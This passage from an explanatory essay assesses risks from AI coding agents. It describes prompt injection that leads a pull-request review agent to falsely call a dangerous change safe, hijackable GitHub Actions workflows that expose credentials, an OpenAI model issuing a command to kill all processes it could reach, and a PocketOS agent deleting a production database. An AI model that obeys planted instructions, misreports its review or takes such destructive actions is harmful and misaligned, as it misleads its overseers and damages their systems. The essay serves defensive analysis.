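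Other harms involve no private data. An agent that reviews pull requests could follow hidden instructions and report that a dangerous change is safe. It would need only to read the change and post a comment, as its task requires. Narrower scope, shorter-lived tokens and staged writes would not stop the false report. The combination rule might not stop it either, since the agent has read nothing private. A person who reviews the code without relying on the agent's report could catch the dangerous change.

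Accidents can also happen within permitted access. In another of OpenAI's replays, after the model's commands had stopped responding, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. It is reasonable to let a coding agent manage its own processes, and the permission's limits at least confined the possible damage to one machine.

### Do demonstrations show what is common?

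These incidents may be a poor guide to everyday risk. Three are demonstrations, and researchers choose targets that will produce a striking result. Invariant Labs and Noma Security sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit when such flaws attract attention. Outside researchers can test only attacks that an outsider could start, so their work covers public repositories and hostile issues more than mistakes inside a company.

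The objection is right that a successful demonstration doesn't show how often anyone attempts an attack or how often it works. It proves only that the attack is possible under the conditions the researchers set up. The four incidents also can't show how much ordinary work each control would block.

There is better evidence that the conditions for such attacks are common. Fendley and colleagues built a tool that analyses workflows and tests whether hostile input can take control of the agent. It found 4,174 hijackable GitHub workflows, which used 15 popular components, including official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The researchers count a workflow as hijackable if an attacker's text reaches the agent and the agent can access and disclose sensitive credentials in the job. The count doesn't show how many of these workflows have been attacked.

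Some of the weaknesses come from examples that vendors publish for others to copy. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) identifies flaws in an official Google example and in a template from GitHub's own collection. In both, text from an issue could influence the model's answer, which then reached a more privileged part of the workflow. Vendors' defaults differ considerably. *GitInject* (2026) lists an Anthropic issue-sorting example that accepts requests from anyone, does not restrict the agent's tools and leaves the repository credential on the machine. A Google example in the same list removes that credential and allows only five shell commands.

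Real attackers also target the credentials that coding agents can reach. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own repositories after hackers planted malware in them. According to researchers it cites, the malware would collect people's credentials when they opened it in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Malware that steals credentials is a different problem from an agent that misuses its permissions after reading a comment.

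The number of public reports may also understate the problem. Companies have little reason to announce that an agent leaked their data, and the vendors in Comment and Control fixed flaws without publishing advisories. OpenAI learned of its model's pull request because it was monitoring a limited internal trial, and a company with less monitoring might not have noticed.

If accidents turn out to be more common than attacks, some of these verdicts matter less. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database without reading hostile text or leaking data, so a combination rule aimed at private data and strangers' instructions would probably have allowed the deletion. A credential without permission to delete the database would have stopped it.
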